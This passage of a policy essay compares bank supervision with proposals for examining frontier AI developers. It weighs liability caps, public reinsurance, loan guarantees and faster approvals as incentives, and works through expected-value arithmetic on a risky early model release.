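Gadinis has the opposite worry, that the president could control the supervisor. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials, Gadinis expects every federal agency except the Federal Reserve to answer to the White House. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A supervisor like the one Wills proposes could therefore become lenient overnight if the president wanted, or pressure a company the president disliked.

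A private AI regulator could also end up following the president's wishes if it reported to the SEC and the SEC answered to the president. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC has gradually taken more control over the rules and decisions of FINRA, a private regulator.

Gadinis instead proposes a system modelled on international accounting, in which an independent board writes standards and outside auditors check that developers follow them. Accounting organisations set up a standards committee in 1973, which operated somewhat like a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules without changes. From 2001, the members of its successor worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

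This history suggests that an industry body can become more independent if the government can offer something the body wants, such as recognition of its rules. But accountants had centuries of practice in measuring profits and debts, while AI auditors would have to check companies against standards that nobody yet knows how to write well. As a result, an auditor could confirm that a company ran a required test without knowing whether the test was any good.

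### New York's financial regulator

New York has already assigned some oversight of AI developers to its bank supervisor, the Department of Financial Services. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, her office said the department would house a new office to assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports. Developers must publish their safety protocols and tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them.

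The department examines banks and insurers, so it has experience with confidential records. But the powers over AI developers that Hochul's office announced are much weaker than the department's powers over banks. They did not include a right to examine a developer on its premises, order it to fix a problem or stop a release. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 18 hours of sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and up to $3 million for later ones.

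The choice of regulator may matter more for sharing information. Narayan proposes that New York pass the confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then see the same evidence without passing their own laws, though the developer would still have chosen how to describe it.

The three plans for a new overseer go much further than New York's.

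| | Legal basis | Who pays | Access | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills, with Bennett's additions | Ban on certain development without supervision | Developers, through fees | Documents, meetings, staff and models | Undoing a deployment or revoking a licence |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Contract, then law | Developers and investors, through a common pool | An employee's | Stopping three listed actions |
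| Hassabis | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US release | AI industry | Models up to 30 days before release | Keeping developers that refuse review out of the US market |

### Finding and paying the staff

All of these bodies would compete with AI companies for the same people. Wills replies that governments can offer public service and real authority even if they won't match private salaries. Some people would take these jobs for less pay, but the Bank Board still lost experienced examiners to the industry it supervised.

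The supervisor could charge fees to the companies it supervises, as Bennett notes financial regulators usually do. Employing 120 supervisors at $500,000 each would cost $60 million a year, less than a third of what Anthropic alone expects to put into its partnership with Accenture each year. But a government might not let its employees earn that much, even if the industry paid. A private body could set salaries more freely, which is one of the better arguments for copying FINRA.

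Nguyen and colleagues also want to make evaluation a profession that people stay in. They suggest scholarships for students who promise to serve, like those American intelligence agencies offer, and rules that discourage evaluators from treating the job as a step towards one at a frontier company. Developers could lend engineers to build shared testing tools. That would help a new body start quickly, but it would then depend on tools built by the companies it was testing.

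### Protecting what supervisors learn

A supervisor with access to every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. Bennett would have supervisors go to the developers' offices to study the inner workings of models, so that the government never holds a copy. Wills calls for strong protection against leaks and attacks.

Bennett's precaution protects the model but not what supervisors learn from it. If a supervisor found that an unreleased model could break a widely used form of encryption, a short note about how it did so could be almost as dangerous as the model itself. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's examinations have never produced a national security secret, while an AI evaluator would soon produce one. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. They want officials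 to agree on these levels before the first dangerous discovery, because governments tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

Bank examiners already manage the first two levels. Adding the third would bring in the intelligence agencies, which may want to use a dangerous capability as well as contain it.

### Keeping supervisors independent

Bennett concedes that regulatory capture is a worse problem under supervision than under other forms of regulation, because supervisors have wide discretion and mostly work in secret. Bennett takes the proposed remedies from Wills, and most are ones bank supervisors use, such as rotation and cooling-off periods.

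Rotation and cooling-off rules would be harder to apply to so few companies. A supervisor who moved to a different developer every five years would be less likely to grow too close to any of them, but would eventually know the secrets of several competitors. A cooling-off rule that covered every frontier developer would bar departing supervisors from most jobs in the field, so fewer experts would agree to become supervisors.

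Tarullo observed that outsiders seldom see supervisors' leniency. To address this, Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act and that somebody else review them. Under this rule, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors would have had to explain their long delay over the enforcement agreement while there was still time for someone to object.

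## What government could offer AI developers in place of deposit insurance

Most plans for an AI supervisor would give developers little in return for opening their records. Banks get insured deposits and access to emergency loans, and most would struggle to operate without them.

Deposit insurance is unusually well suited to being offered in exchange for examination. A bank always needs it, because depositors can withdraw their money on any day. The FDIC can raise a bank's premium when examiners find problems, and it can end the insurance of a bank that ignores warnings. If a bank fails, the FDIC loses only money, and no more than the insured deposits. The insurance also makes that loss less likely by preventing runs. Examiners look for the problems that would cost the FDIC money, so examination also protects the insurance fund.

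### Limits on liability

A legal limit on what a developer owes after a disaster would be valuable to frontier developers, who have good reason to fear lawsuits. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The limit would cost the government nothing until a disaster happened.

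Capping liability would give AI developers less reason to avoid harm. A hypothetical developer worth $500 billion could gain $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $3 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $30 billion, so the early release is a bad bet for society. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so even without a cap its own expected loss is only $5 billion. A $50 billion cap would reduce that to $0.5 billion.

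| | No cap | Cap of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from early release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Developer's expected loss | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer's expected profit | $15 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Expected harm that nobody compensates | $25 billion | $29.5 billion |

The developer releases the model with or without a cap. Even without one, the public would bear $2.5 trillion of a $3 trillion disaster, and it receives nothing for taking that risk. An AI developer can put the public at risk in this way without government help, whereas a bank's owners need insured deposits to gamble so cheaply with other people's money.

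The cap weakens the developer's incentives further. With it, the developer would hold the model back only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 40 percent, rather than 4 percent. The cap also discourages smaller precautions. Suppose $2 billion of extra testing would halve the risk. Without the cap, the testing would save the developer $2.5 billion in expected losses, so it would be worth paying for. With the cap, it would save the developer only $0.25 billion, so the developer would skip it, even though it would reduce total expected harm by $15 billion.

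A government might still accept this if the developer agreed to examination in exchange for the cap. The cap moves $4.5 billion of expected loss from the developer to the public. To offset that, examination would have to cut the chance of disaster from 1 percent to about 0.85 percent. Good examiners might well achieve that reduction, but nobody could measure whether they had.

Developers who think a disaster is unlikely would place little value on protection from one, and they may be the developers who most need inspecting. If this developer put the chance at 0.1 percent, the cap would be worth only $0.45 billion to it.

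Illinois legislators have considered something close to this trade in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", which include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, if a model helps someone use a weapon of mass destruction or does something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a report on the model. It could also qualify by having a similar protocol and giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

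The access under SB 3444 would be optional, since a developer could get the same protection by publishing the documents. It would cover models but not the company's records or staff. Because the bill protects developers only from the largest claims, a developer might owe more for destroying $900 million of property than for destroying $2 billion. OpenAI backed the bill, and Anthropic backed a rival one. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak.

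Other states have tied legal protection more closely to outside checks. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan, promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, to give companies some protection from liability if they volunteer to be certified by an independent organisation. A California bill based on the plan stalled in 2025, but Connecticut enacted a version in June 2026. From July 2027, Connecticut can license up to five verification organisations, and their approval of a particular use of AI will count as evidence if someone sues. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a verified company is not liable. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed a serious risk it discovered later.

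The Ohio conditions are good because a developer that lied to its examiners would lose its protection. But losing verification would be a milder penalty than losing deposit insurance, which would immediately threaten a bank's business. The developer could carry on as before, with a weaker defence if anyone sued.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposes the opposite: a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. This would help victims who could not otherwise win in court. It would not change the developer's choice in the example, which already assumes that the developer pays for harm until its money runs out.

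### Public reinsurance

Government could instead insure the largest losses, as it does for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover for a nuclear accident. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. If the government promised in advance to do the same for AI, it could "extract something in return". Developers could be required to accept examination as part of that exchange.

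The middle layer resembles the mutual liability of Indiana's banks and would likewise give each developer a reason to want the others inspected strictly.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI but wait for better data on losses before starting it. It cites an industry sketch with a first layer of $500 million and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. Together, these would cover a $20 billion disaster without public money. In a $3 trillion disaster, a $30 billion pool would leave 99 percent of the loss to the government, unless Congress limited the public's share too.

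Insurance could matter a great deal to developers because their customers need it. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, and CSIS argues that many businesses will not use a technology they can't insure. If public reinsurance restored that coverage, a developer that lost it might also lose customers. But the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a private market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks, and that would make the government's offer less valuable.

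The government would also have to set a price. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that developers pay compulsory fees based on their risk, which experts would estimate in surveys. In the example above, a fee of $30 billion would turn the developer's $20 billion gain into a $10 billion loss, so it would wait. But if the experts put the chance of disaster at 0.5 percent, the fee would be $15 billion and the developer would release the model. The experts would have to distinguish between these probabilities for a kind of event that has never happened.

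Investors might help estimate the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The interest they demand would reflect how likely they think the disaster is. Investors would still need information from inside the developers, so the government would need examination to price the benefit it offers, as well as receiving examination in return for it.

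Reinsurance creates moral hazard if the government charges too little for it. According to an industry report cited by CSIS, federal terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and has encouraged risk-taking. Withdrawing cover from a reckless developer would also deprive its victims of compensation, while the developer could still lose no more than it was worth. The threat of withdrawal would work better if the law barred developers from operating without insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends making insurance mandatory, with strict but limited liability.

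### Loan guarantees and the "backstop" dispute

Frontier developers most urgently need money for data centres. In that respect, a government guarantee of their debts would be the closest match to what banks receive.

At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure, according to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 6 November that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. On 7 November, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI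 Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted officials saying that a backstop was not under consideration.

OpenAI had sought some public help, recently proposing that AI data centres be made eligible for federal manufacturing incentives (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) saw no parallel with banks, because technology companies fail all the time.

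Private companies may supply some of the support that government refused. In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). A guarantee of that size would save the borrower $2.5 billion a year if it lowered the interest rate by 1 percentage point. If the government provided the guarantee instead, and the borrower defaulted and creditors recovered 40 percent, taxpayers would owe $150 billion, about nine times what Silicon Valley Bank's failure was expected to cost the deposit insurance fund.

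A loan guarantee is also a poor match for safety inspections, because it insures lenders against a developer running out of money. A developer could repay every loan and still release a dangerous model. Officials trying to prevent losses on the guarantee might neglect such dangers, as Wells Fargo's examiners neglected fake accounts that seemed unlikely to make the bank fail. They might also be reluctant to delay a release that would help the developer repay its debts.

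Public ownership could create the same conflict. Altman reportedly raised the idea of leading AI companies giving the government a 5 percent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Taxpayers would share in the profits, but the government would also gain from releases its inspectors wanted to stop.

*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that a bailout has already begun. It points to public contracts, looser rules for selling data centre debt, and a bill the Senate passed in November that would help developers build data centres. It calls much of this a covert bailout, meaning one that props up companies through favourable rules rather than cash. That label is a stretch for measures that also serve other purposes. But if these measures help developers, the government is giving away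 benefits it could have offered in exchange for examination.

Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to rule out a rescue now. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), he warns that banks, insurers and pension funds are helping to finance the AI boom, so a collapse could spread. That danger also makes a promise never to intervene hard to believe. The government had not promised to protect Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors, yet it did so within a weekend. Agreeing the terms of a rescue in advance would let the government demand inspections while developers still wanted something from it. But it would also encourage investors to take more risk, because they could count on being rescued.

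### Faster releases, contracts and information

Faster permission to release a model would shift less financial risk to the public than insurance would. If a model would earn $100 million a day, a 30-day government review would cost its developer $3 billion. A developer that had let examiners follow the model throughout its training might reasonably skip much of that wait. Wills comes closest to proposing this, and expects that companies open with their supervisors would receive lighter oversight. Bank supervisors already do something similar when they let well-managed companies enter more kinds of business.

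Faster approval of new models would be valuable as a reward only if developers otherwise had to wait. It would also put examiners under pressure to finish before the planned release date, and the public would suffer if they approved a dangerous model. But examiners could withdraw the privilege from one developer without closing it or cancelling anyone's insurance, which makes the threat of withdrawal easier to believe.

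Government could easily make its contracts conditional on examination, and agencies already buy AI from the leading developers. A developer that lost a contract would lose the revenue and perhaps some prestige, but a company with a billion users could do without most government contracts. An agency that relied on one developer's model might have more trouble finding a replacement than the developer would have making up the lost business.

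Officials could also offer information. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Developers would benefit from warnings about hackers trying to steal their models. But withholding a warning to punish a developer would help the hackers, so the government could not sensibly threaten to do so.

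Access to public computers might attract university researchers and start-ups. It would matter much less to a company like Anthropic, which already buys enormous amounts of computing power. A public computer large enough to attract a frontier developer would be extremely expensive, and lending it out could speed up the work that examiners were supposed to check.

### How bank losses differ from AI harms

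Even if government offered AI developers the right benefit, examiners would still lack an agreed measure comparable to bank capital. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with the risks on its books. Capital is a late and imperfect signal, but everyone can calculate it in roughly the same way, and a low figure triggers action. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026) published a federal bill that defines catastrophic risk partly by its possible results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Examiners could use this definition to identify which harms count, but not to calculate how close a developer is to causing one.

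The FDIC can also end a bank's troubles by selling what it can and paying the insured depositors. A government could take over an AI developer in much the same way and switch off the models on its computers. But it could not recover stolen copies of a model or make people forget how to build a weapon that a model had helped them design, so the harm might continue long after the company closed.

The most important difference is that money can repay a depositor. Someone who loses $10,000 in a failed bank and gets $10,000 from the FDIC is about as well off as before. Nobody can compensate people who have died, although a court can award money to their families. The $3 trillion in the example puts a price on the harm but can't undo it. Trout points out that few people, if any, might be left to hold responsible after an existential catastrophe, one that destroyed humanity or permanently ruined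 its future.

### Examination without payment

The same differences make examination more valuable, because society has to rely more on prevention when nobody can repay the victims or reverse the damage. In the example, the threat of bankruptcy did not stop the developer from releasing its model, but an examiner with the power to delay the release could have. Even reducing the chance of a $3 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would prevent $300 million in expected harm, five times the annual cost of the 120 well-paid supervisors considered earlier.

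Government can also make examination a condition of operating, as Wills proposes, without offering anything like deposit insurance. Illinois now requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS says that New York also requires audits, but that neither state licenses the auditors or attaches legal consequences to the results.

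A bipartisan draft in Congress would be stricter. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation within a year and every six months after that, and give it timely access to unredacted material. Federal officials could order extra audits after a serious incident. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers could shop for a lenient verifier, as bond issuers did with rating agencies before 2008. CSIS, whose report Fathom funded, replies that public licences and rules against conflicts of interest would guard against this. These measures would help, but verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient if they wanted to be hired again.

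The draft's fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation might not be enough either. A year of maximum fines for one violation would total $365 million, less than 2 percent of what the developer in the example could gain by releasing early. A supervisor would have much more influence if developers needed its permission to train and release frontier models. A developer would need that permission all the time, the supervisor could restrict it in stages, and granting it would not require taxpayers to cover any of the developer's losses.

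Compulsory examination can give inspectors access to records, but it can't make employees volunteer what they know. Limited protection from penalties can encourage them to, and it is partly why pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports of near misses every year with a confidential American reporting system. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force recommended something similar. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the task force asked agencies to limit regulatory penalties for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes the offer as covering companies that suffer AI-driven attacks and report them voluntarily in good faith. Either version would cost the public far less than a $450 billion reduction in what a developer could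 owe its victims.
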